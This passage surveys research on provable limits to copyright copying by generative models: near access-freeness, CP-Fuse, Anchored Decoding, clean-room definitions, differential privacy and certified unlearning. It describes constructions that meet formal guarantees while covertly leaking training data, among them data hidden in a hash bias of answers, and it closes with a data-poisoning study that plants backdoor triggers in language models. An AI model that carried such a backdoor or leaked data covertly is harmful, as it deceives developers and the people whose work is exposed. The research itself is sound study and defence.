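|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All other outputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total variation distance is 0.5, so k is at most one bit. The bound is exact here because every other output becomes twice as likely. The combined model never produces either text, although both source models often copy.

A version for KL divergence replaces the minimum with the square root of q₁ · q₂. It gives the same distribution in this example, but its theorem only guarantees that the divergence is at most two bits, while the actual divergence is one bit.

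The bound k depends on how much the two models overlap. It is one bit when the overlap Z is one half, and about 20 bits when Z is one in a million. If the models have no output in common, no distribution is within a finite k of both, and consensus sampling declines to answer. When the models agree, quality suffers little compared with either one, because the total variation distance between p and either model is no larger than the distance between the two, but each model has learned from only half the data.

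### Rejecting outputs that depend on one work

CP-k avoids that last drawback by starting from a model p trained on everything. It draws an output y and accepts it only if log₂(p(y | x)/q(y | x)) is at most k for every safe model q. Otherwise it draws again. If CP-k accepts a draw with probability ν, each accepted output becomes 1/ν times as likely as it was under p. The final guarantee is therefore k + log₂(1/ν) bits, and an answer takes 1/ν draws on average.

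Lowering k makes the test stricter but also lowers ν, which adds to the bound and to the running time. Setting k at the median log-ratio accepts half of all draws and adds exactly one bit to the bound. A smoothed variant accepts y with probability min{1, 2^k · q(y | x)/p(y | x)}, using the q that makes this probability smallest. With k = 0 and model 1 as p, this variant reproduces CP-Δ without computing Z, but it needs about a million draws per answer if the overlap is one in a million.

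Both methods require at least one model that never saw the work. If a work appears in m training examples, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts and train a model on each. The m examples can fall in at most m parts, so at least one part doesn't contain the work. The algorithm then takes the minimum over all m + 1 models. This scales poorly with m. A novel quoted on 1,000 web pages would need 1,001 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data, and their output distributions could overlap very little.

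Developers can instead group related examples by content or author and keep each group in one part. Vyas and colleagues expect this grouping to be approximate but good enough for most works, but Chen and colleagues argue that quotations, excerpts and fan fiction make it impossible to isolate everything derived from a popular book.

### The first experiments

In 2023 Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. They added many copies of two other images, which they treated as copyrighted. The copies made up about 2% of the enlarged dataset. A diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in steps, reproduced both images after training on the full dataset. They also trained two more models, each on a half of the data that contained only one of the two images.

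The log-ratios between the full model and the safe models fell into two separate clusters, and the higher one contained only copies. A threshold of 500 bits removed that cluster. CP-k rejected 3.5% of samples, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy.

Even with a factor of 2^500, the probability of generating an exact copy of a typical CIFAR-10 image is less than 2^-7000, because such an image has a probability of about 2^-7680 under a good model. This does not bound the probability of a near-copy, which depends on the reference probability of the whole set of similar images. The budget also covers every intermediate step of noise removal, because the probability of the finished image alone is hard to compute.

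The text experiment applied CP-Δ to each token, using two 350-million-parameter models trained on separate parts of C4, a collection of web pages. The bound on k averaged 0.228 bits per token, compared with an entropy (average unpredictability) of 3.225 bits. If every passage behaved like this average, the bound for 100 tokens would total about 23 bits, and their reference probability would be about 2^-322. Prediction error fell from 3.2 to 3.16. With 125-million-parameter models, the bound averaged 0.508 bits per token, so larger models' predictions appeared to be more alike.

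However, the averages come from random points in the training text, and the two models differ most on memorized passages. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind their extrapolation will not strictly hold.

### Why combining token by token can still copy

Suppose model 1 has memorized a passage and gives each next token of it a probability of 0.99, while model 2 gives that token 0.1. The minimum for that token is 0.1. All other tokens together have a probability of 0.01 under model 1, so their minima add up to at most 0.01. After rescaling, the memorized token has a probability of at least 0.1/0.11, or 91%.

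Over 50 tokens, this version of CP-Δ reproduces the passage with a probability of about 0.9% or more, compared with 10^-50 for model 2 alone. Applied to whole answers, CP-Δ would divide that 10^-50 only once by the overlap between the models, whereas the token version divides by a small overlap at every step. Its theorem still holds, but k is now at least 159 bits, which is enough to offset nearly all of the passage's low probability under model 2.

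*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) proposes CP-Fuse to correct this. CP-Fuse also combines two models trained on separate material, but it takes into account the text generated so far. At each token, it looks for the distribution that minimises the larger of two accumulated divergences, one from each model. The solution is a product of powers of the two models' probabilities, and a search over a small grid finds the exponents.

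If the text so far is much more likely under model 1, CP-Fuse shifts weight towards model 2. Abad and colleagues prove a balancing property: either the text including the next token has, on average, the same log-probability under both models, or CP-Fuse samples the next token only from the model under which the text so far is less likely. CP-Fuse therefore favors a passage that only model 1 has learned less and less as the passage gets longer.

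For a severe test, they fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples each for 50 passes, until the models reproduced their training data. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact matches with one model's training examples in the worst 5% of cases. The last row is for the other model, which did not train on those examples, so it shows how much text matches by chance.

| | Python exercises | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
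|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Token-by-token CP-Δ (KL version) | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Model without access | 43 | 42 | 26 |

CP-Fuse came close to chance, and its code passed about as many tests as the unprotected models' code. Giving an attacker longer openings of the memorized stories did not noticeably lengthen the exact matches. But the balancing property describes an average over next tokens and does not fix k in advance, so it gives no numerical limit on the probability of copying. The method also assumes that no protected work appears in both halves of the data, which the experiment was set up to ensure.

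Fine-tuning on private data creates a different problem because it changes the probabilities of many tokens that have little to do with any secret. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) introduces SCP-Δr, which measures each token's probability relative to the base model before fine-tuning. The method smooths a token's probability towards the base model's if fine-tuning changed it little, and keeps the larger changes, which carry most of what the models learned. Smoothing improves the bound for the affected tokens, and the paper reports bounds orders of magnitude better than those of earlier NAF methods. However, the method rarely smooths tokens that fine-tuning made much more likely. A memorized secret can consist of such tokens, and protecting them still depends on comparing the separately trained models.

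### Anchored Decoding

Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, works with an existing model, unlike methods that split the training data. It pairs a "risky" model that may have memorized protected books with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The researchers trained their own 1.8-billion-parameter safe model, TinyComma, so that it would share a vocabulary with Llama 3.1 70B.

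At each token, the method looks for the distribution closest to the risky model whose KL divergence from the safe model is within the current budget. If the risky model is already within budget, the method uses it unchanged. Otherwise the solution is a weighted geometric mean,

p(y) ∝ p_safe(y)^w · p_risky(y)^(1−w),

with the weight w just large enough to meet the limit. KL divergences add up over a sequence, so an allowance of k per token over T tokens gives a total budget K = kT.

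A fixed allowance per token would be larger than needed for easy words and too small for unusual ones. Anchored Decoding therefore carries over whatever a token does not use. The allowance for each token is k times the number of tokens so far, including the current one, minus the amount already used.

It also reduces the budget at the start of some answers. For each token of the prompt, it computes the log-ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's, then subtracts the average of the five largest log-ratios from the budget. When these are high, which suggests that the risky model may have seen the text before, the first few tokens of the answer must come from the safe model. He and colleagues found that copying mostly begins early in a continuation, and that removing this deduction made the results slightly worse.

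The experiments used six pairs of models, combining two safe models with three risky ones, on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. In five pairs, the two models had different vocabularies, so those tests used a version of the method that works on bytes, the units in which computers store text. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models while keeping nearly the original fluency and factual accuracy.

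With TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, 53% of statements in short biographies were correct at the best settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. The figure was 9% for TinyComma alone and 44% for the best competing method. CP-Fuse reached 20%, but it was not designed to combine a strong model with a weak one, as it had to here. As the budget grew, accuracy recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones, because the small safe model produces few correct facts about either group and the risky model is also unreliable about obscure people.

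Generation was 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone. The byte version was 1.5 times slower and took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, mostly because of the debt calculation.

### How little a KL budget guarantees

The main theorem for Anchored Decoding limits the KL divergence of whole answers to K. To see what this implies for copying, let E be the set of outputs that contain a protected passage, and write p(E) and q(E) for its probabilities under the combined and safe models. The earlier lower bound on KL divergence for events with two outcomes applies, with η = p(E) and α = q(E). It equals p(E) log(1/q(E)), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is at most log 2. So K ≥ p(E) log(1/q(E)) − log 2, which rearranges to

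p(E) ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/q(E)).

Unlike the event bound, which multiplies the reference probability by a fixed factor, this bound depends only on the logarithm of that probability, so making the passage a billion times rarer barely changes the limit. No general formula can do better, apart from the small log 2 term, because a model that recites the passage with probability p(E) and otherwise answers exactly like the safe model comes very close to the limit.

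He and colleagues express budgets in nats, the natural-logarithm unit; one nat is 1.44 bits. They tried budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token for answers of up to 200 tokens, and highlight 1.5 as a representative setting with strong protection. The table applies both bounds to a 200-token passage whose tokens each have a probability of 1/8 under the safe model. The passage's total probability is 2^-600, which corresponds to 416 nats.

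| Allowance per token | Total budget K | Limit if K bounds KL divergence | Limit if K bounds max divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 20 nats | 5% | 10^-172 |
| 0.5 nats | 100 nats | 24% | 10^-137 |
| 1.5 nats | 300 nats | 72% | 10^-50 |
| 2 nats | 400 nats | 96% | 10^-7 |
| 3 nats | 600 nats | none | none |

At the representative setting, the KL theorem alone allows the system to recite the passage in 72% of answers. The guarantee is no stronger for longer passages, because the total allowance grows as fast as the passage's rarity. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% for this passage would require an allowance of about 0.017 nats per token, a sixth of the smallest value tested.

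The algorithm is safer than its main theorem guarantees, because it enforces the allowance after every possible beginning of a text, not just on average. If no unused allowance has carried over from earlier tokens, an allowance of 1.5 nats can raise a token's probability from 1/8 to at most 89%, so the probability of 50 such tokens in a row is at most about 0.2%. In an example using the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the output at 10 nats per token did not copy the book, although no theorem ruled it out. At 15 nats per token, the output reproduced the next lines just as Llama's did.

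Banking unused budget undoes part of this protection. Suppose an answer begins with 100 tokens that both models predict equally well, such as a familiar list. At 1.5 nats per token, the method has saved 150 nats by the end of the list, and it adds another 150 over the next 100 tokens. Reciting a 100-token passage of the same kind uses 208 nats, so the budget never runs short and the risky model can write the whole passage. A debt would prevent this only if it exceeded 92 nats, which is implausible for an average of five log-ratios. The copying tests used direct continuations of the novels, so they did not cover this case.

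He and colleagues also give a version based on max divergence, which caps each token's probability at e^k times its value under the safe model and scales up the risky model's remaining probabilities to make the total 1. With an allowance of 1.5 nats, a token cannot become more than 4.5 times as likely as under the safe model. This version satisfies the event bound. In their tests, it balanced fluency against copying better than the KL version did, but balanced factual accuracy against copying less well. That seems a small drawback for a developer who wants a provable limit on copying. Banking still matters, however, because a total budget of 300 nats cannot protect a passage whose rarity is 208 nats. The total has to stay well below the rarity of the shortest passage the developer wants to protect, however long the answer is.

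### Choosing and checking the reference

The value of k depends on the choice of safe model, which the definition leaves open. Chen and colleagues object that a defendant in a copyright case could pick a different safe model for each prompt and work, and that one with more money could train better candidates and report a smaller k. Fixing the safe model before deployment, as Anchored Decoding does, largely answers this objection but does not ensure that the model is free of copyrighted text. It can still learn famous lines from novels that appear in openly licensed blogs and forums, and He and colleagues note that their method can limit how much worse the combined system is than the safe model but cannot remove what the safe model has learned.

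Checking k from outside is also hard. For an arbitrary pair of models, an exact calculation has to cover every possible answer. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers and averaging their log-ratios, which is accurate with enough samples. But a passage that appears once in a million answers will probably be missing from a sample of a thousand, so a low estimate is only weak evidence against rare copying. CP-k is easier to check because its guarantee depends only on the chosen threshold and the share of draws it accepts.

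The NAF guarantee covers only one answer to one prompt at a time, even when k is correct and the reference model never saw the work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) shows that NAF permits verbatim copying when users combine many prompts or build a prompt from a work's unprotected ideas.

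## Copying that near access-freeness permits, and the clean-room definition

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025, revised in 2026), Aloni Cohen constructs two models that satisfy the NAF theorems but still leak their training data. Because people writing with a model usually send many prompts and adjust them as they go, Cohen proposes a definition that covers everything a user does with the model, and proves that differential privacy can meet it.

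### Copying a book from its theme

The first construction starts from an observation by Thomas Steinke about CP-Δ, the algorithm that trains one model on each half of the data and samples in proportion to the smaller of their two probabilities. CP-Δ accepts any training procedure, so Cohen uses one that trains an ordinary model but also stores every training text in a lookup table, indexed by a description of the text's ideas. Copyright does not protect ideas, so the description contains nothing protected. When a prompt matches a description in the table, the model returns the stored text. Otherwise it answers normally.

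Suppose a work c is in the first half of the data, no other work in either half has the same ideas, and the prompt is the description of c.

1. Model 1 returns c with probability 1 and gives every other output a probability of 0.
2. Model 2 has no matching entry, so it answers normally and gives c a tiny probability, say 2^-300.
3. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2^-300 for c and 0 for everything else.
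4. CP-Δ rescales these values to add up to 1, which gives c the whole probability.

The combined model therefore returns c word for word every time. Cohen suggests that such a model could answer a request for rhymed advice about getting through life with the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

This does not contradict the theorem for CP-Δ, which bounds the divergence separately for each prompt and does not guarantee that the bound is small. Here the two models overlap by only 2^-300, so the bound is 300 bits. The resulting limit on the probability of copying is 2^300 · 2^-300 = 1, which rules nothing out. The attack works because no single cap on the divergence applies to all prompts, and because the user can choose a prompt that depends on the training data. A developer could block it by refusing to answer whenever the overlap is too small. CP-k, which rejects outputs above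 a fixed log-ratio, would reject every draw on this prompt and never finish.

The construction also needs model 1 to give c a probability very close to 1. If model 1 gave c a probability of 99% and spread the other 1% over answers to which model 2 gave at least as much probability, the overlap would be at least 1%. CP-Δ would then return c with probability at most 100 · 2^-300. Cohen accepts that NAF may still be useful in many natural settings. But in *VA3*, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) greatly increased the probability of getting infringing images from real, protected image generators by querying them repeatedly with prompts chosen for that purpose.

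### Recovering the dataset a few bits at a time

Capping the divergence for every prompt also fails to prevent copying. In the second construction, the safe model ignores the prompt and prints random bits. With k = 20, the deployed model reads the prompt as a position in the dataset and prints the 20 bits stored there. The safe model prints the same 20 bits with probability 2^-20, so the max divergence is exactly 20 bits and the deployed model is 20-NAF on every prompt. A poem of 1,000 characters occupies 8,000 bits, so a user can recover it with 400 prompts.

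A smaller k slows the user down but does not stop them from recovering the poem. When k is below 1, the deployed model answers each prompt with a single bit that is slightly more likely to be correct than wrong. At k = 0.1 the bit is correct 53.6% of the time, so the user repeats each prompt and takes the majority answer. About 5,300 repetitions per bit, or 42 million prompts in all, are enough to recover the whole poem with 99% probability.

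The event bound still holds, because no single answer resembles the poem and the user assembles the copy afterwards. The attack exploits the lack of a total limit across answers in NAF. Cohen notes that the construction also works with more realistic references than a chatbot that prints random bits. The model can hide the data in a slight bias in a hash of its answers, a short number computed from their text, while the answers look ordinary.

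### Tainted training and blameless users

Cohen calls a training procedure tainted if a single user strategy can extract training works from any dataset the developer chooses. The strategy receives only the ideas of one work in the dataset and access to the model, and it must produce something substantially similar to a training work with probability above 99%. Because the strategy is fixed before the dataset is chosen, the user cannot have supplied the text. Both constructions are tainted, and Cohen argues that a meaningful definition of copyright protection must exclude such procedures.

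Cohen's clean-room definition cannot exclude all copying, since anyone can paste a poem into a prompt and ask for it back. It therefore protects only users who would not have copied anyway. It borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a specification without seeing the original. Each protected work c has its own imaginary clean room, where the developer removes everything derived from c from the training data, including copies and adaptations, and retrains the model on the rest. The same user then uses the retrained model.

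- A user is **β-blameless** if, in the clean room for any protected work c, their finished work is substantially similar to c with probability at most β. The same limit of β also has to cover protected works from which nothing in the dataset stems.
- Training is **(κ, β)-clean** if every β-blameless user of the real model produces something substantially similar to a protected work with probability at most κ.

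Users may send any number of prompts, edit the answers and know the protected works from elsewhere. Someone who pastes in a poem would also copy it in the clean room, so they are not blameless and get no protection. Cohen proves that clean training cannot be tainted if authors can express the same ideas in many sufficiently different ways.

The definition relies on the law to determine what counts as an idea and when two works are substantially similar. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia tried to answer the second question in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022) by comparing how complex it is to produce the later work with and without access to the earlier one. Cohen's proofs do not depend on the answer.

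### What differential privacy guarantees a blameless user

The main positive theorem applies to what Cohen calls a golden dataset, in which at most one item stems from any protected work. That item may be the work itself or something derived from it. Let N_D be the number of protected works from which something in the dataset stems. If training is (ε, δ)-DP with one item as the unit of privacy, it is (κ, β)-clean whenever

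κ ≥ (e^ε · N_D + 1) · β + N_D · δ.

The proof compares the real model with each clean room in turn:

1. In a golden dataset, removing everything that stems from c removes at most one item. DP therefore limits how much the model can change.
2. The user's whole session is post-processing, however many prompts it takes. If the user would copy c with probability at most β in the clean room, they copy it with probability at most e^ε · β + δ using the real model.
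3. Adding up this limit over all N_D works, plus β for protected works that never reached the dataset, gives the formula.

The factor N_D appears because the user could accidentally copy any of these works, and blamelessness limits the probability separately for each. Cohen considers a dataset with N_D = 200,000 and ε = 5, and compares Stephen King writing a bestseller, who tolerates a risk of one in a billion, with someone writing a wedding toast, who tolerates one in ten. With δ = 0, the formula requires β to be at most about κ/(e^ε · N_D), which is about κ/(3 × 10^7) here, so the values of β that Cohen prints are too large.

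| | Novelist | Wedding toast |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk κ | 10^-9 | 0.1 |
| β required by the theorem | 3.4 × 10^-17 | 3.4 × 10^-9 |
| β printed in the paper | 10^-15 | 10^-6 |
| Limit on copying at the printed β | 3 × 10^-8 | none |

The requirement is about 30 times stricter than the printed figure for the novelist and 300 times stricter for the toast, but the theorem is unaffected. The theorem also requires a δ below 5 × 10^-15 for the novelist. With VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10^-10, the last term alone would be 2.2 × 10^-5.

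Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10^-6 or 10^-9. At 10^-9, the risk of copying is at most about 3%, which is acceptable for the toast. The novelist has no such option, because the limit would be 2 × 10^-4 even with ε = 0, and Cohen advises writing without the model in that case.

Summing over all N_D works surely overstates the risk, since a realistic picture of a bird will not resemble the Cat in the Hat. A better theorem might count only works that share the user's ideas. If there were 100 such works and the others carried no risk, the limit at β = 10^-9 would fall from 3% to 0.0015%.

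### Building a golden dataset

Removing duplicate files is not enough to make a dataset golden, because a parody and a licensed translation of the same novel both count as derived from it, although they may share few exact sentences. Recognising the connection can require legal judgment and knowledge of works outside the dataset, and missing it can greatly weaken the guarantee. By group privacy, a work copied or adapted in four items at ε = 5 would multiply β by e^20, or about 5 × 10^8, and would add more to the limit than the other 200,000 works combined.

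Cohen thinks that building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to train a foundation model from scratch is hopeless. A golden dataset would at least stay golden, because expired copyrights only remove works from consideration and nothing already in the dataset can derive from a later work.

Cohen suggests fine-tuning as a more practical use, but the base model would then need its own guarantee because of what it has already memorized. Suppose it can recite a novel that is not in the fine-tuning data. Every clean room would still contain the memorized novel, because clean rooms are made by removing items from the fine-tuning data. If the model led a user to copy the novel, the user would count as blameworthy however careful they were, and the theorem would not protect them.

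Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen strongly believes that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, but admits to having no good argument for it. The paper instead proposes that when copying happens, the model provider should compensate the copyright holder if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts can check this by examining the data, without having to reconstruct the user's intentions.

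### Objections from copyright law

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that DP and NAF are both too strict and too lenient to serve as tests of infringement. They are too strict because the law allows, and even encourages, authors to draw on earlier works. An American court let the broadcaster CBS use a writer's theory about the gangster John Dillinger, and the Supreme Court accepted 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". A NAF budget of 20 bits is too small for a 30-token quotation in a book review, which would need 90 bits at three bits per token, even if the quotation is fair use.

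A more permissive reference model does not easily fix this. Suppose the safe model for a song has learned to parody it without copying it. NAF also requires the deployed model to stay close to the safe models for all other works. If any of those models never learned from the song, it gives the parody almost no probability, so the deployed model can hardly produce the parody either. Elkin-Koren and colleagues conclude that every safe model would have to use the song in the permitted way.

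Their example of excessive leniency is Andy Warhol's series of 16 portraits of the singer Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright without being trained on the photograph, so leaving out only the photograph would not make the reference model safe.

Cohen agrees with both criticisms but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. The aim is a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement, so a definition that is too strict is only less useful, while one that is too lenient fails at that aim. The golden dataset addresses the leniency, since it could include at most one of the 17 Prince images. This reply is fair for someone who wants a safe tool, but it does not help a court decide whether a particular output infringes, and it leaves the hardest legal questions to whoever prepares the data.

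In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) object to the legal reasoning behind NAF. They point out that someone who copied a text from the plaintiff cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. They adapt an old example from Judge Learned Hand, in which someone who has never read Keats independently writes "Ode on a Grecian Urn". Both poets would own a copyright in their versions. A person who copied the second poet could not escape liability by saying that they would otherwise have copied Keats.

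NAF can allow this. If both poems are in the training data, a model trained without one can still recite the other, so the reference probability is high and the event bound permits copying. Cohen concedes that the legal defence fails, because the developer did have access to the work. Any protection NAF gives comes from making similar outputs unlikely. But Cohen's definition also handles this case badly. Neither poem derives from the other, so removing one leaves the other in the clean room. If the model trained there leads a user to the text, the definition counts that user as blameworthy.

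Liability for direct infringement does not depend on intent either. A court held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying the melody of "He's So Fine", and Lee and colleagues think the idea of subconscious copying fits generative models, whose workings nobody can inspect, well. A user who is blameless in Cohen's sense may therefore still be liable, and Cohen's argument is about who should be liable. Among those who design NAF methods, Vyas and colleagues state that their work cannot guarantee the absence of infringement in all settings, and He and colleagues warn against drawing any legal conclusions from theirs.

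### Treating the model itself as the copy

All these definitions concern what a user obtains from a model. But some legal scholars argue that the weights themselves can be a copy if someone can extract a protected work from them. *The Access–Similarity Lens* (Saha, Huang and colleagues, presented at the differential privacy workshop TPDP 2026) turns this view into two games between a copyright holder and a developer.

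In the access game, the developer flips a coin to decide whether to train on the items that share protected expression with the copyright holder's work. The copyright holder sees the model, the work and the rest of the data, and guesses whether the model was trained on those items. In the similarity game, the copyright holder starts with partial knowledge of the work, such as a picture's caption, and tries to reconstruct the work closely enough. A developer can rebut an accusation by proving that every strategy has a low success rate.

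DP provides such a proof for both games if its unit of privacy covers all the items that share expression with the work. A test with a 1% false accusation rate can then detect real access at a rate of at most e^ε · 1% + δ, and reconstruction succeeds with probability at most e^ε times that of the best blind guess, plus δ. NAF guarantees neither bound. Saha and colleagues extend Cohen's second construction to prove that for any k above zero, some k-NAF model lets a copyright holder win both games almost every time.

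They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics abstracts and stories, and the image generator Stable Diffusion on two sets of pictures. CP-k barely reduced the success of known attacks, even with stricter thresholds, whereas DP training reduced it substantially. On Pokémon pictures, an automatic quality score fell from 0.812 to 0.729 with DP at ε = 5 and to 0.799 with CP-k. The weak result for CP-k is unsurprising because NAF does not limit the weights. The protection observed with DP in the access game exceeds what the theorem guarantees, since at ε = 5 and a false accusation rate of 1%, the formula gives a limit of 148%.

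Unlike Cohen's theorem, the reconstruction bound covers hostile users, and it has no factor N_D. But it applies to one copyright holder's work at a time, so a bound for all works together would again require a sum. It also gives no protection against someone who already knows the full text, since their blind guess always succeeds.

Saha and colleagues argue that their guarantees are easier to audit than NAF or clean-room protection, because a copyright holder can refute a claimed limit with an attack that exceeds it. As with DP, however, an auditor cannot test the limits in the access game using only the released model. The auditor has to train repeatedly with and without the disputed items, which requires the developer's data and code.

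## Limiting the influence of chosen training documents and proving what was used

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training document. Sometimes the developer knows which documents are at issue, for example because a person has asked it to delete their data or a court has ruled on a particular book, and can try to undo the influence of those documents alone. Planted documents are harder to handle because nobody has identified them, so a useful limit has to cover any set of documents of a given size. Outsiders who rely on such limits also need evidence of what the training data contained.

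### Removing documents by retraining

The surest way to remove the influence of documents is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Because the new model is trained without them, it is the reference model in the event bound, and the divergence is zero. But every removal request then requires a full training run.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, make this cheaper with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). They require that training on a document and then unlearning it gives exactly the same distribution of models as never training on it. Differential privacy with ε above zero does not meet this standard, because each document keeps some influence. SISA works as follows:

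1. The developer splits the data into separate shards and trains one model on each.
2. Within a shard, training adds the data one slice at a time, and the developer saves the weights before each new slice.
3. When a removal request arrives, the developer finds the shard that holds the document, loads the weights saved before its slice, and retrains from there.
4. The system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.

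With 20 shards, one request affects a twentieth of the data. If each stage trains on all the slices so far, restarting from a saved point cuts the work on that shard by up to another third on average. The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. For example, 60 random requests would affect about 95% of the shards. This is consistent with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three requests per shard.

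"Machine Unlearning" tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Retraining was 4.63 times faster for eight deletion requests on shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on house-number images, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder photograph dataset, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had learned from too little data. Starting every shard from a pretrained model recovered much of the lost accuracy, but SISA cannot then remove anything from the pretraining data.

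Developers also have to adopt SISA before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers can't add it to a model that has already been trained, such as Llama 3 405B.

### Certified removal

Certified removal changes the trained model directly and proves that the result is statistically close to a retrained one. The definition comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Let A be the training procedure, D the dataset, x the document and M the removal procedure. M achieves ε-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every x in it and every set T of models,

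e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

A relaxed version adds a small δ, as in differential privacy. Generating outputs is again post-processing, so the probability of any unwanted output is at most e^ε times its probability after retraining, plus δ. Retraining satisfies the definition with ε = 0, and a model trained with differential privacy satisfies it without any removal step.

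New weights that are numerically close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a removed example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a certain example was in the data. If a removal procedure only shrinks this weight to 0.001, anyone who sees the weight knows that the example was there. The procedure must therefore add noise to hide whatever it fails to remove.

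The method applies to linear models with a convex loss. The loss measures the model's error, and a strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point where training ends.

1. Before training, the developer adds a random tilt to the bowl, which moves the lowest point slightly.
2. To remove an example, the developer uses the slope and curvature of the bowl to estimate where the lowest point would be without it, and moves the weights there in one step.
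3. The estimate is slightly off, so some slope remains. A theorem limits this slope to 1/(λ²(n − 1)) for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.
4. A model with a little slope left is the exact lowest point for a slightly different tilt. If the random tilts vary much more than the remaining slope, both tilts are almost equally likely, which gives the factor e^ε.

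The remaining slopes add up over successive removals, and the developer retrains when the total exceeds a budget. In a test on photographs of scenes, a fixed public network extracted features, and a linear classifier used them to sort the photographs. Making the classifier able to support more than 10,000 removals before retraining reduced its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal was over 250 times faster than retraining.

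The loss of a large neural network has many low points. If a certain document had been left out, training might have ended at a different one, and the slope and curvature at the current point are not enough to determine which. The proof therefore fails, and Guo and colleagues list such losses as unsupported. The calculation would also be impractical because the table of curvatures for a billion weights has 10^18 entries.

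*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) avoids assumptions about the loss by adding more noise. Its main procedure first shrinks the weights to a fixed maximum length, so that models trained with and without the documents start a limited distance apart. It then trains on the remaining data with clipping and noise, much as DP-SGD does, which limits how far the two models can drift apart and hides the difference. The reference model comes from applying the same noisy procedure to a model that never saw the documents. This is enough for the event bound, but the reference model may be worse than one produced by ordinary retraining.

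The whole set of removed documents counts as one unit. With ε = 1, the experiments removed a random tenth of the data, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. A DP guarantee for single images would cover the same set only with its ε multiplied by 5,000.

However, the networks had only about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. In one CIFAR-10 run, the procedure shrank the whole weight vector to a length of at most 20, then added a noise vector about 35 long in a single step. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then recovered with ordinary training, taking 23 passes through the data to reach 50%, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. With the same noise per weight, the noise vector for a billion weights would be about 7,900 long, and Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that large models are a challenge. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports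 that a small image model fell from 88% accuracy to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 further training steps. It proposes adding the noise to one block of weights at a time, which keeps the same guarantee with less damage.

### What the remaining documents imply

Even perfect removal only makes a model behave as if it had never seen the documents, and such a model may still produce what the developer wanted to prevent. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned the format of telephone numbers, which can still generate a particular number after the developer has deleted every page containing it. The model is no more likely to produce that number than any other, but it is more likely to reproduce a famous character. The paper cites CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Its training data included personal photographs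 in which he appeared, and it could draw him on request.

Removing more documents can still miss relevant ones or discard harmless ones. To stop a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer could delete the official pictures but miss photos of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove a lot of material nobody objects to.

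A user can also supply missing information. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's records, but the data still include similar people. If a user's prompt gives the person's address and age, the model may correctly infer their health. In the event bound, the factor is 1, but the reference probability is high. Brown and colleagues found the same gap in DP. Removal is therefore a poor way to prevent harm that follows from general knowledge.

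### Documents planted by an attacker

An attacker who publishes web pages can place documents in a training set without the developer noticing. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many such documents an attack needs (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more data for larger models, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The planted documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor.

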